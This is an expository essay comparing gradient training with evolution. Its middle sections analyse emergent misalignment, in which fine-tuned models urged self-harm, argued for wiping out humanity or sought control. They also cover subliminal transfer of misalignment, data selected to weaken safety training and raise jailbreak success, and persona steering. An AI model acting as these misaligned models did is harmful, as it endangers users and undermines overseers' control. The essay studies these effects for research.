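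The measure that Vergara-Browne and colleagues define also differs from K(y|x) because it depends on a model's weights, not only on its current behaviour. The weights can contain abilities that the model doesn't currently show, so two models that behave alike on a set of test questions could differ greatly in what they can easily learn.

A rule that is short to state in ordinary language can still be hard to learn through fine-tuning. In experiments by Gröger and colleagues, rank-64 LoRAs trained on the rule "Count the vowels and give the remainder after dividing by three" reached only 55% and 52% accuracy in two models, where guessing scores 33%. The length that matters is probably that of a description made of operations the network can already perform while it reads the input, and nobody has a general way to measure it.

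## Why training one behaviour changes others

Fine-tuning a model on one behaviour often changes other behaviours that don't appear in the training data. Similarly, when animal breeders select for one trait, other traits change too, because many genes affect several traits. For small changes, the same mathematics describes the side effects in both cases.

### The matrix behind the side effects

Suppose we score a network on several traits, such as its tendency to write insecure code or give harmful advice. We use scores that change smoothly with the weights, such as the probability of a particular answer. Each score then has a gradient with respect to the weights. Let J be the matrix whose rows are these gradients. A small weight change δ changes the scores by approximately Jδ.

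If δ is random noise, with independent entries of mean zero and variance σ², the average change in every trait is about zero, but the changes can be correlated. Their covariance matrix is

average of (Jδ)(Jδ)ᵀ = J × average of (δδᵀ) × Jᵀ = σ²JJᵀ

The symbol ᵀ turns rows into columns. The last step works because the average of δδᵀ is σ² times the identity matrix. Each entry of JJᵀ is the overlap between two traits' gradients, which we get by multiplying them weight by weight and adding the products.

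Training replaces the noise with a directed step. Let β list how strongly the training objective favours each trait. The gradient step is δ = ηJᵀβ, where η is the learning rate, so

change in traits = ηJJᵀβ

A step that favours only one trait therefore moves every other trait in proportion to the overlap between the two traits' gradients. If the traits are the network's outputs on individual inputs, the matrix of these overlaps, JJᵀ, is the neural tangent kernel.

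In quantitative genetics, the study of traits that many genes affect, the matching formula is Lande's equation:

response = Gβ

The response is the change in the average traits from one generation to the next. The selection gradient β lists how fast fitness rises with each trait, and the G-matrix contains the variances and covariances of the heritable variation in those traits. If the genes vary independently, each with variance σ², and their effects add up, then G = σ²JJᵀ, where J now lists the effects of genes on traits. In general the genes have some covariance matrix C, and G = JCJᵀ. Optimizers can change the network's matrix in a similar way. Adam, for instance, inserts a diagonal matrix between J and Jᵀ that contains a separate step size for each weight.

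Suppose two traits each have variance 1 and their covariance is 0.8. If selection favours only trait 1, with β = (0.5, 0), the response is (0.5, 0.4), so trait 2 changes 0.8 times as much as trait 1 even though selection doesn't act on it. A network with two weights behaves the same way if the traits' gradients are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). The dot product of these gradients is 0.8, so a small step along trait 1's gradient that raises trait 1 by 0.1 also raises trait 2 by 0.08.

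Trait 1 can change alone, but more slowly. Selection also has to act against trait 2, with β = (0.5, −0.4). The response is then (0.18, 0), which is 36% of the original gain in trait 1. In the network, the weights have to move about 1.7 times as far for the same gain in trait 1.

### When the linear picture fails

These formulas hold only for small changes, as Dufour and colleagues found when they added noise to the weights of language models.

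The gradients change over a long training run. Suppose trait 1 equals a weight u, and trait 2 equals u × v. Their gradients are (1, 0) and (v, u), so the overlap is v. If v is 0, raising u has no effect on trait 2. If other training has moved v to 0.5, raising u increases trait 2 by half as much as trait 1. If v is −0.5, raising u lowers trait 2. The overlaps at the start of training can therefore poorly predict the side effects at the end. The G-matrix has the same limitation, because selection, mutation and chance change it over many generations.

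### Emergent misalignment

The best-known side effect of fine-tuning is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful data produces harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on code with security flaws. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and argued for wiping out humanity. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes the dataset as having 6,000 insecure examples and 6,000 matched secure ones. Training on the secure code did not have this effect, nor did training on insecure code that the prompts requested for teaching purposes.

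The effect can be large in smaller open models. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, fine-tuned four models with 7 to 27 billion weights on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each, and another language model graded the answers from 0 to 100. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned, compared with at most 0.42% after training on good advice in the same fields.

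The linear picture predicts a separate change for each behaviour, so a single overall rate can't test it. Domingues and colleagues measured eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, in eight models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. Models with nearly the same overall rate often differed in which behaviours had changed. In earlier work they cite, training on insecure code mainly led to privacy violations and attempts to gain control, while training on incorrect advice led to harmful recommendations.

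Misalignment that stays within the training subject also seems harder to produce than general misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, cite work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that training reaches a generally misaligned solution more efficiently than a narrow one. In the example with two traits, changing one trait alone likewise takes a longer step. Zhang and colleagues trained a model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. None led to a solution that fitted the training data equally well and was much better aligned elsewhere.

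### Whether the gradients overlap

If the initial gradients explain emergent misalignment, the gradients of insecure code should overlap with those of harmful answers before fine-tuning begins. Reddy and colleagues tested this with the original dataset by comparing a compressed gradient for each code example with the gradients of harmful answers that fine-tuned models had given to questions unrelated to code. The table shows how often a random insecure example was more similar to the harmful answers than a random secure example was, with 50% expected by chance.

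| Model | Gradients before fine-tuning | Gradients after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 55% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 43% | 87% |

Before fine-tuning, the overlap was close to chance, and for Mistral it was in the wrong direction. This is evidence against the simplest linear explanation. The overlap after fine-tuning doesn't support that explanation, because fine-tuning may have created it, much as the overlap in the example with u and v appears only after v has changed. The test used gradients from only the last four blocks of layers, so it could have missed an overlap elsewhere. Its results also varied erratically across models. When Reddy and colleagues compared the fine-tuned Qwen model's gradients for code with its gradients for Mistral's harmful answers, the figure fell to 25%.

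Gradients calculated in advance better predict a different side effect, the loss of safety training. Reddy and colleagues used a small Qwen model to search Tulu 3, a general fine-tuning dataset of 939,343 examples, for the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. They then trained three other models without these examples. An automated attack that makes models comply with harmful requests succeeded less often against all three. Against a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights, it succeeded 37% of the time instead of 47.7%. When a language model chose which 20% to remove by reading the text, the attack still succeeded 47.3% of the time.

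Reddy and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by He and colleagues that worked in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless-looking examples, chosen because their gradients resembled those of harmful answers, raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Both experiments changed the training data and measured the result, so they are better evidence than a correlation between gradients and behaviour.

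### Which questions change most

For a single weight matrix, the overlap between two examples splits into two factors. Let x be the activations that enter the matrix, and let e be the gradient of the score with respect to the numbers that come out. The gradient for the matrix is exᵀ, so the overlap between examples 1 and 2 is

(e1 · e2)(x1 · x2)

The factor x1 · x2 measures how similar the activations are, and e1 · e2 measures whether the two scores respond similarly to changes in the output. Other things being equal, fine-tuning should have more effect on questions whose activations resemble those of the training prompts.

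In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) took 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured, before fine-tuning, how far each prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the closer prompts tended to receive more harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. This probably overstates how well distance predicts harmfulness for single prompts, because they averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that worked best.

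Zhang and colleagues predicted alignment scores for individual questions in two sets, one of 320 questions and one of 1,414. Activations from before fine-tuning explained 20% to 50% of the variation in these scores. The formula suggests that they didn't explain more partly because a prompt's activations carry little information about the factor e1 · e2, which depends on the answers.

When a model is trained to be misaligned on one kind of prompt, how much the misalignment spreads to other prompts depends more on their task than on their subject. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They misaligned a model on one combination at a time and tested it on all 12. Misalignment spread more evenly across subjects than across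 tasks, and it was usually highest on the task used in training. It also spread readily between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do.

The format of the data also has a large effect. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code. For example, a question about exercise and blood donation became a request for a function that returns the answer. They also rewrote insecure code as advice. With similar content, the code format produced on average 52.5% less misalignment than the advice format. Most test questions resemble requests for advice, so training prompts in the advice format probably have activations more similar to those of the test prompts.

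Even the length of the answers can matter. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on good and bad financial advice. Forty good examples seemed to realign it, and further training on bad advice then had no effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the bad advice misaligned the model again.

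### How pretraining changes the spread

A model's initial gradients depend on its pretraining. Askin and colleagues studied this with artificial data and a small model they pretrained from scratch. The inputs were sequences of tokens, and each task had two valid answers, such as the first or last item in a sequence. They labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned", though neither had moral content. After pretraining, they trained the model to give the aligned answer everywhere, then to give the misaligned answer for one task and subject.

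On the easiest task, the spread of misalignment to other subjects stayed between 15% and 18% as the share of misaligned answers in pretraining rose from 32.5% to 100%. On the hardest task, the spread rose from about 7% to 15%. Part of that increase came from stronger misalignment on the training subject, but the spread also rose as a share of that misalignment, from 20% to 37%.

In a related experiment, misalignment spread further on tasks that the model had learned well. Askin and colleagues suggest that a model handles a well-learned task with the same computations for every subject, so changing them for one subject changes them for the others. This would also make the gradients for different subjects overlap. The experiment shows that behaviour can spread this way without any concept of harm or an evil character, but it mostly concerns spread between subjects within one task, which is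 a smaller jump than from insecure code to violent advice.

### Learning a trait from unrelated data

The linear picture also predicts a surprising effect, known as subliminal learning, in models that learn from other models. Askin and colleagues describe work by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who trained a "student" model on number sequences from a "teacher" model that preferred owls. The student came to prefer owls too.

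*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a version with misalignment, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the insecure code and used it to generate number sequences. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training on the rest could still make a student model misaligned.

If the teacher and student start from the same weights, we can derive this effect from the overlap between gradients. Suppose a trait has gradient h, and a small step εh turns the starting model into the teacher. Take any input, and let g be the gradient of the model's output on it. The teacher's output now differs from the student's by about ε(g · h). Training the student to match the teacher moves the student's weights by ηε(g · h)g, which changes the student's trait by

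ηε(g · h)(g · h) = ηε(g · h)²

A square is never negative, so to a first approximation the student's trait moves towards the teacher's or stays the same, whatever the input. If both gradients have length 1 and their overlap is 0.6, matching the teacher on this one input gives the student 36% of the teacher's change in the trait.

If the student starts from different weights, its gradients also differ. The square becomes a product of two overlaps, one from each model. That product can be negative, so the trait has no general tendency to pass from one model to the other.

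Askin and colleagues tested subliminal learning with teacher models that they had misaligned on medical or sports prompts. The students started from the same model as the teachers, Llama-3.1-8B, and learned from either varied everyday prompts or mathematics problems. The original model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, and the teachers did so 83.3% of the time on average. The table shows the students' rates.

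| How the student learned | Varied prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Writing its own answers, with the teacher's probabilities as the score | 67.2% | 24.5% |

Students trained on mathematics problems picked up much less misalignment, although they trained on over six times as many examples. They still became several times as misaligned as the original model. This happened even when the text was the standard solutions to the problems and the teacher supplied only its probabilities. The misalignment rate was 21.8% in that case, and a hidden message in the teacher's text can't explain it because the teacher didn't write the text.

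The teacher also determined where the misalignment appeared. In Qwen3-14B, students of a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring gave misaligned answers to 65% of medical tutoring prompts, and to 62% when a different model, misaligned on sports summaries, wrote the training answers. When the sports model was the teacher, students gave misaligned answers to 5% to 9% of the medical tutoring prompts, whichever model wrote the training answers. This fits the derivation, in which the direction h comes from the teacher and the training inputs affect only how much of it the student picks up.

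### Relearning part of a skill

Overlapping gradients can also restore forgotten behaviour. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* (Stone, 2007) describes an experiment in which people learned the positions of letters on a scrambled keyboard and later forgot some of them. When they relearned part of the layout, they also got better at the letters they had not practised again. Stone calls this free-lunch learning.

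A linear network shows why this can happen. Its output is w · x, so the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is x. Suppose the network has learned two associations, whose inputs x1 and x2 have length 1 and a dot product of 0.8. Random noise then moves the weights away from the solution. Relearning the second association removes the part of the noise that lies along x2. Since x1 points partly in the same direction, this also removes on average 0.8², or 64%, of the squared error on the first association.

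When a network with 100 weights has partly forgotten a set of associations, relearning 50 of them halves the expected squared error on the others, provided the inputs point in random directions. *Free-Lunch Learning* proves that this improvement becomes more likely as the number of weights increases. The relearned associations need not contain information about the others, because the weights still hold most of what the network had learned. Harvey and Stone (1996) found that even training on new, unrelated associations usually improves recall of the old ones.

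However, Stone and Jupp (2008) proved in *Falling towards Forgetfulness* that if a network forgets by shrinking all its weights towards zero, relearning part of the material makes the rest worse on average. Suppose the weights in the example shrink by half, the correct output for x2 is 1, and the correct output for x1 is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Before relearning, the squared error on x1 is 0.25. Relearning x2 adds 0.4 to the output for x1, which lowers the squared error to 0.01 if the correct output is 1 but raises it to 0.81 if it is −1. The average squared error therefore rises from 0.25 to 0.41. The overlap is 0.8 in both cases, so it isn't enough to predict whether relearning x2 will improve the output for x1.

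Stone also simulated evolution in populations of 1,000 linear networks. Each network learned only half of a set of 20 associations, but its fitness depended on all of them. The populations evolved starting weights from which learning one half of the associations also improved performance on the other half, and they adapted faster than populations without this effect. Selection favoured this side effect because it improved current fitness, so the result doesn't depend on selection for evolvability itself.

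Free-lunch learning may help explain why misaligned models are easy to realign. Askin and colleagues found that aligned data from almost any combination of task and subject brought misalignment close to zero everywhere. If the matrix JJᵀ were fixed, training in the opposite direction should produce the same pattern of side effects with the sign reversed, so realignment should also depend on the task. The results may differ from this prediction because the models had already had extensive safety training, and a little aligned data restored what they had partly lost. The misalignment rate also can't fall below zero, which could hide differences between tasks.

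### Personas and other explanations

A popular explanation of emergent misalignment is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, or personas, and that narrow fine-tuning strengthens a malicious one. Vetter and colleagues looked for such personas with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activations into simpler features. They then added single features to the activations of aligned models. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a feature linked to attempts to unlock an "evil" assistant made 62% of the answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful fine-tuning. Adding randomly chosen features had almost no effect. Subtracting certain features from misaligned models reduced the share of misaligned answers to about 1%.

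These features can produce or suppress misalignment, but that doesn't explain why training on narrow data strengthens them. Vetter and colleagues traced them to web pages about villains and domination, yet fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably misalign the models. Fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. The difference could be due to the question-and-answer format or to the language model's style. Zhang and colleagues caused broad misalignment with human-written answers to chemistry questions, which suggests that the format matters more.

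A persona could explain why gradients overlap. Suppose the gradient of each trait i consists of a part a_i along one persona direction of length 1 and a part that affects no other trait. The overlap between traits i and j is then a_i × a_j, so training any one trait would change the others in the same proportions. This would also fit Gröger and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning often causes much the same shift on every input. But the different profiles that Domingues and colleagues measured make a single persona unlikely.

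Li and colleagues provide further evidence against a single general direction of misalignment. They fine-tuned versions of Olmo, an open model, on different data and compared the directions in which activations shift, on average, when each version gives misaligned answers. The directions for medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical direction from the medical model reduced its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised the rate to 15.3%.

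Li and colleagues also argue against the persona explanation altogether. When they made models malicious with an instruction instead of fine-tuning, harmfulness no longer depended on distance from the training data, with an average correlation of −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models. For Olmo, it was −0.66 with the instruction, almost the same as the −0.65 after fine-tuning. The result is also consistent with a persona that is more active on some prompts than on others.

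Another possibility is that fine-tuning erodes safety training and brings back older behaviour. Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with versions from before any assistant training. On the two larger sets of questions, the alignment scores had an average correlation of only about 0.3, so this erosion is at best part of the explanation.

Correlated gradients explain subliminal learning well, because the derivation predicts both that the trait passes through unrelated data and that the teacher determines its direction. They explain emergent misalignment less completely, since the measured overlap before fine-tuning was close to chance. The importance of task and format fits the gradient account, but it also fits the simpler view that models generalize to prompts similar to their training data. A better test would measure JJᵀ for the eight behaviours that Domingues and colleagues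 studied, both before and during fine-tuning, and compare the predicted changes with the observed ones. If the matrix from before training predicted the observed changes, the linear account would be enough. If only the later matrices did, researchers would still have to explain why training aligns those particular gradients.

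## Where random mutation fails as a model of gradient updates

The best argument for treating training as a kind of evolution is mathematical. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved that a network which changes only through small random mutations follows gradient descent on average. Their procedure uses a single network and repeats these steps:

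1. Add an independent random number with mean zero and standard deviation σ to each weight.
2. Keep the mutation if the loss does not rise.
3. If the loss rises by ΔU, keep the mutation with probability exp(−βΔU), and otherwise undo it.

The number β determines how strict the selection is.

### Why small mutations add up to a gradient step

Let g be the gradient of the loss and ε a small mutation that raises the loss, so that ε · g is positive. The opposite mutation, −ε, is equally likely and lowers the loss by about the same amount. The network always keeps −ε, and it keeps ε with a probability of about 1 − β(ε · g). The average movement from the two is therefore

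½[−ε + (1 − β(ε · g))ε] = −½β(ε · g)ε

Averaged over all mutations, (ε · g)ε equals σ²g, so

average change in weights per mutation = −(βσ²/2) × gradient of the loss

This is a gradient step with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If β is infinite, no mutation that raises the loss survives. The average step still points against the gradient, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope.

Whitelam and colleagues checked this with a network of 90 weights that learned to reproduce a sine curve. The weights averaged over 1,000 runs of mutation stayed close to those from gradient descent, though the largest ones differed somewhat. The average of 100 runs also matched gradient descent in a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters. The match got worse as the mutations got larger.

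The proof assumes that the loss is a fixed function of the weights, that it is nearly linear over the length of a mutation, and that mutations are equally likely in all directions. These assumptions nearly guarantee the result, because when a search treats all directions alike and tests only nearby points, only the gradient can make one direction better than another. Many kinds of local search would follow the gradient on average, including some that have little in common with evolution.

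A single run can also look very different from the average. With infinite β and d weights, each step makes about 0.4σ of progress along the slope but also adds noise of length about σ√(d/2). On a constant slope, progress grows in proportion to the number of steps and noise in proportion to its square root, so progress exceeds the noise after about πd steps. That is about 23,500 steps for the network with 7,489 parameters, and 22 billion for a model with 7 billion weights.

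### How much further a gradient step goes

A random perturbation ε to a network's d weights, with standard deviation σ per weight, has a length of about σ√d. To first order, it changes the loss by ε · g, where g is the gradient, and this change typically has a size of about σ|g|. A step of the same length straight down the gradient lowers the loss by about σ√d|g|, which is √d times as much, or about 84,000 times for a network with 7 billion weights.

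Selection reduces this disadvantage only slightly. The best of 5,000 perturbations moves about 3.7σ in the useful direction. The table gives the figures for 7 billion weights and σ = 0.001.

| Change to the weights | Length | First-order fall in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Typical helpful perturbation | 84 | 0.001 × \|g\| |
| Best of 5,000 perturbations | 84 | 0.0037 × \|g\| |
| Gradient step of the same length | 84 | 84 × \|g\| |
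| Gradient step as useful as the best perturbation | 0.0037 | 0.0037 × \|g\| |

The gradient step of length 84 is about 23,000 times as effective as the best of 5,000 guesses. Doubling the best guess's progress would take several trillion guesses. The third row is unrealistic, though, because the slope would change long before the end of such a step. The last row is a fairer comparison, in which a tiny gradient step achieves as much as the best guess.

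Random search can still work near a pretrained model because most of the noise does little harm there. Suppose the loss curves upwards equally strongly in r directions, one of them along the gradient, and is flat in all the others. The noise then causes harm in proportion to r, not d. If we choose the best σ for the random search and the best step size for gradient descent, the best of many guesses achieves roughly this share of a single gradient step's improvement:

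m² / (m² + r − 1)

Here m is the best guess's progress in units of σ, about 3.7 for 5,000 guesses. If all 7 billion directions were curved, the share would be about two billionths. If r were 207, the intrinsic dimension that Aghajanyan and colleagues measured for one task, the share would be about 6%. Intrinsic dimension isn't the same as the number of curved directions, so this is only an illustration, but it shows why the number of weights can be a misleading measure of difficulty.

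Some direct evidence supports this. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) reports that gradient-free methods needed fewer steps to match SGD when the intrinsic dimension was lower, in some cases even though the model had more weights. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) give a related theoretical reason in *Learning Dynamics of Zeroth-Order Optimization*. An update estimated from random perturbations depends on the gradients' projections onto a few random directions. With enough directions, such projections roughly preserve the overlaps between gradients. The error depends mainly on the number of perturbations and the size of the output, not on the number of weights.

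### Behaviours that random sampling almost never finds

Suppose a behaviour requires each of 100 weights to be in a particular range, and a random draw has a one-in-ten chance of putting each weight in its range. The chance that a draw gets all 100 right is 10^(−100). If the loss falls as each weight approaches its range, the gradient gives a correction for every weight, and training can improve all of them at once. Repeated mutation and selection can also produce the behaviour by keeping partial progress, but each round provides much less information. Choosing the best of 5,000 mutants gives only about 12 bits, whereas a gradient contains a number for every weight.

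Gan and Isola recall that in 2001 Schmidhuber, Hochreiter and Bengio found that random guessing solved some benchmark problems. The three concluded that those benchmarks were too easy, not that guessing was a good way to learn. Guessing became useful for language models only after pretraining with gradient descent.

An answer's rarity can slow reinforcement learning without slowing supervised training. Suppose a model gives a certain answer with probability p, and p is a logistic (S-shaped) function of a single adjustable score. Supervised training shows the model the answer and uses the loss −ln p, whose slope with respect to the score has size 1 − p. This is close to 1 however rare the answer is. Reinforcement learning that gives the answer a reward of 1 has an average slope of p(1 − p), which is about one millionth if p is one in a million.

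Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning because the model has to produce an answer before it can be rewarded for it. If the answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing on each attempt, the model needs about 693,000 attempts for an even chance of producing it once. The same formula describes the arrival of a new phenotype, with mutants in place of sampled answers. The advantage of frequent phenotypes therefore carries over fairly directly to reinforcement learning, but not to supervised fine-tuning.

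When networks are trained from random weights, SGD mostly finds the functions that are common under random sampling, but that doesn't show that it can't find rare ones.

### Short descriptions that give no slope

A behaviour can also be simple to describe but very hard to learn by following gradients. The standard example is parity, the function that tells you whether the number of ones in a chosen set of inputs is odd. XOR is the parity of two inputs. With 50 inputs, 50 bits are enough to specify which inputs are in the set. A little over 50 random examples are usually enough to identify the set, and a computer can then find it quickly by solving linear equations.

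Gradient descent has almost nothing to follow. Let the outputs be −1 and 1, and suppose a network f trains on a parity p with a squared-error loss. For a weight w, the only part of the gradient that depends on p is the average over all inputs x of

p(x) × (slope of f(x) with respect to w)

This average measures how strongly the parity correlates with the slope of the network's output. Any two different parities agree on exactly half the inputs, so the 2^50 parities are uncorrelated with each other, and the squares of their correlations with the slope add up to the slope's average square. A randomly chosen parity's share of that total is on average one part in 2^50. The square root of that share is about 3 × 10^(−8), so the useful part of the gradient is typically about that fraction of the slope's usual size. The random error from a batch of 1,000 examples is about a million times larger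 than the useful part.

Mutation and selection would have the same problem with parity, because the scores of neighbouring networks differ by equally tiny amounts. So a behaviour with a short description can still be hard to learn by either method, and parity isn't evidence that evolution can learn things gradients can't. This is consistent with the complexity bounds, which are only upper limits.

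The training data can remove the difficulty. Suppose each input is 1 three quarters of the time and −1 otherwise, and the target is the parity of three inputs, which in this notation is their product. Each of the three has a covariance of about 0.19 with the target, while the irrelevant inputs have none. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) cites a 2020 proof by Daniely and Malach that networks can learn parities from some unbalanced distributions of this kind.

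Intermediate goals help too. In a target such as x1 + x1x2 + x1x2x3, the first term gives a slope towards x1, and learning x1 makes the second term easier to find. Abbe and colleagues call this structure a staircase. A pure parity, such as x1x2x3 alone, has no lower-order terms to learn first. Learning a staircase is similar to evolution under goals with shared parts, where useful modules can accumulate before the final goal appears.

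Architecture also matters. In Paren's experiments, about half of the inputs counted towards the parity. Transformers tolerated incorrect labels better but did poorly on larger parities even with plenty of data, whereas simple layered networks improved steadily with more data. A wider transformer trained on 30 times as many examples for twice as many steps did worse than the smaller setup. Paren attributes this to slower optimization, because with large datasets accuracy stayed low even on the training examples. The transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the simple networks and used different learning rates, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of architecture.

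### What determines the direction of a gradient step

Unlike a mutation, a gradient step gets its direction from the training data, and this matters for side effects. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) shows that if fine-tuning moved the weights in a random direction, it would almost never affect a small set of directions on which safe behaviour depends. If there were 1,000 such directions among 7 billion, they would receive on average one seven-millionth of the step's squared length. Fine-tuning on unrelated data should then be harmless, but real fine-tuning runs systematically contradict this prediction.

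SGD has random noise because each batch contains different examples, but the data shape this noise too. Suppose half the examples push two weights by (1, 1) and the other half push them by (−1, −1). The average push is zero, but an uneven batch moves both weights up or both down, never one up and the other down. Random mutation would be as likely to move them in opposite directions as in the same direction.

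If a network fits every example exactly under a squared-error loss, all the gradients are zero and SGD stops changing the weights. A biological population in the same position keeps drifting through its neutral set. Wagner's argument requires this drift, so a large neutral set is less useful to plain gradient descent, although weight decay or added noise can keep the weights moving.

The way we parameterize the weights also affects mutation and gradient descent differently. Suppose we replace a weight w with 10v and train v instead. The network can still represent the same functions, but a mutation of a given size changes w ten times as much when applied to v as when applied directly to w. A gradient step with the same learning rate changes w a hundred times as much, because the gradient with respect to v is ten times larger and any change in v is multiplied by ten in w. With Adam, which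 adapts the step size for each weight separately, the change in w is only about ten times as large.

Even among methods that use random noise, the quality of the gradient estimate depends on where the noise is added. *An Educated Guess* (2026) describes node perturbation, which adds noise to a layer's signals instead of its weights. For a single layer with 4,096 inputs, this reduces the variance of the estimated gradient by a factor of 4,096. The reduction is smaller when noise is added to several layers at once.

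### Discrete mutations, populations and recombination

The proof by Whitelam and colleagues needs mutations that can be as small as we like. A point mutation in RNA changes a whole nucleotide, which can be enough to change the entire structure. But because these mutations are discrete, we can count a sequence's neighbours exactly. Normally distributed noise on real-valued weights can in principle turn any setting into any other, so every setting is a neighbour of every other. Gašperov and Đurasević (2023), in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search*, suggest setting a maximum distance to restore the idea of a neighbourhood. They also propose measuring evolvability by how much the behaviours of two random offspring differ on average, which requires no list of neighbours.

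Ferigo and colleagues measured evolvability as the average difference in fitness between parents and offspring and found that it depended heavily on the evolutionary algorithm. So even within evolutionary computing, describing a set of weights as evolvable without naming the search method can be misleading.

A biological population can also hold several variants at once and combine their mutations through sex, whereas a standard training run has only one set of weights. The closest equivalent to recombination is averaging the weights of several models. Dufour and colleagues averaged 50 models from a random search around OLMo 3 7B. Across seven tasks, the averaged model scored between 1.5 points below and 3.3 points above the original. On Countdown it gained 1.8 points, far less than when the perturbed models voted. Averaging 50 independent sets of noise shrinks the noise to about a seventh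 of its length, so the averaged model is close to the original and keeps little except any useful change the 50 share.

Networks that started from different random weights are usually harder to average, because units in the same position may have different functions. Sexual reproduction largely avoids this problem because members of a species mostly have the same genes in the same places.

### Why evolution strategies are more than approximate gradients

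It is natural to regard evolution strategies as a way of estimating the gradient. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, argue that they optimize something else, namely the average score of the whole cloud of perturbed copies. For moderate noise, this average is approximately

score at the centre + (σ²/2) × sum of the score's curvatures

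Suppose a narrow peak has a score of 10 and curvatures that sum to −8, and a broad hill has a score of 8 and curvatures that sum to −2. With σ = 1, their average scores are about 6 and 7. Evolution strategies therefore favour the hill, although the peak is higher.

Lehman and colleagues showed this on simple landscapes with two parameters. On one, the score rose towards a central point but was zero in a small hole around it. With wide noise, the search settled in the middle of the hole, because the points sampled around it had the highest average score. On another landscape, a gap with a score of zero separated the start from a better region. With wide noise, the search crossed the gap, but it did not cross when there was nothing better on the other side. Plain gradient following never crossed. With momentum, which carries earlier movement forward, it crossed in both cases, even when it ended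 up with a score of zero.

They then compared networks with about 167,000 weights that controlled a simulated walking robot. Evolution strategies, a genetic algorithm and a gradient method called TRPO had trained these networks to similar scores. When Lehman and colleagues added noise to the weights, the networks from evolution strategies kept much more of their performance. The genetic algorithm also used random mutations, yet its networks were the least robust. Random mutation alone therefore doesn't explain the robustness, and averaging the scores of the perturbed copies probably does. (With high mutation rates, ordinary evolution can favour robust genotypes too.)

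*Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) disputes the importance of this difference. As the number of weights grows, evolution strategies become equivalent to finite differences, the standard way of estimating slopes from small changes. Both approximate the true gradient if σ is small enough. But σ measures the change to each weight, and the total change across all weights is much larger. For the walking robot, σ was 0.02 and the total change had a length of about 8. Finite differences with steps that large need not match the gradient at the unperturbed weights, so the equivalence doesn't rule out that evolution strategies favour robust weights.

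The averaged score also has a slope where the original score has none. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) notes that this holds even if the original score jumps. For example, suppose a unit succeeds only if its single weight is above zero, and the weight is −1. The original score's gradient is zero there, but with σ = 1, about 16% of perturbed copies succeed. Moving the centre to −0.9 raises this to 18%, and the search can follow that increase.

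In language models, evolution strategies also move the weights much further than gradient updates do. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B with evolution strategies and with GRPO, which uses gradients. On Countdown, evolution strategies raised the model's accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%, and GRPO raised it to 74.5%. Evolution strategies moved the weights a distance of 87, while GRPO moved them only 1.0.

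A random walk explains the larger distance. In flat directions, the scores contain no useful information, so each update adds noise. If α is the learning rate, N the number of copies and T the number of updates, the expected squared distance is

α²dT / N

With α = 0.00075, N = 30, T = 100 and 4 billion weights, the squared distance is 7,500, so the distance is about 87, which matches what Hoy and colleagues measured. Their theory also predicts that the two methods' updates will be almost perpendicular, and the measured cosine similarity was about 10^(−4). Performance nevertheless stayed high along the straight line between the two trained models. Evolution strategies therefore drift through flat directions much as populations drift through neutral sets, while an idealized gradient method doesn't move in those directions.

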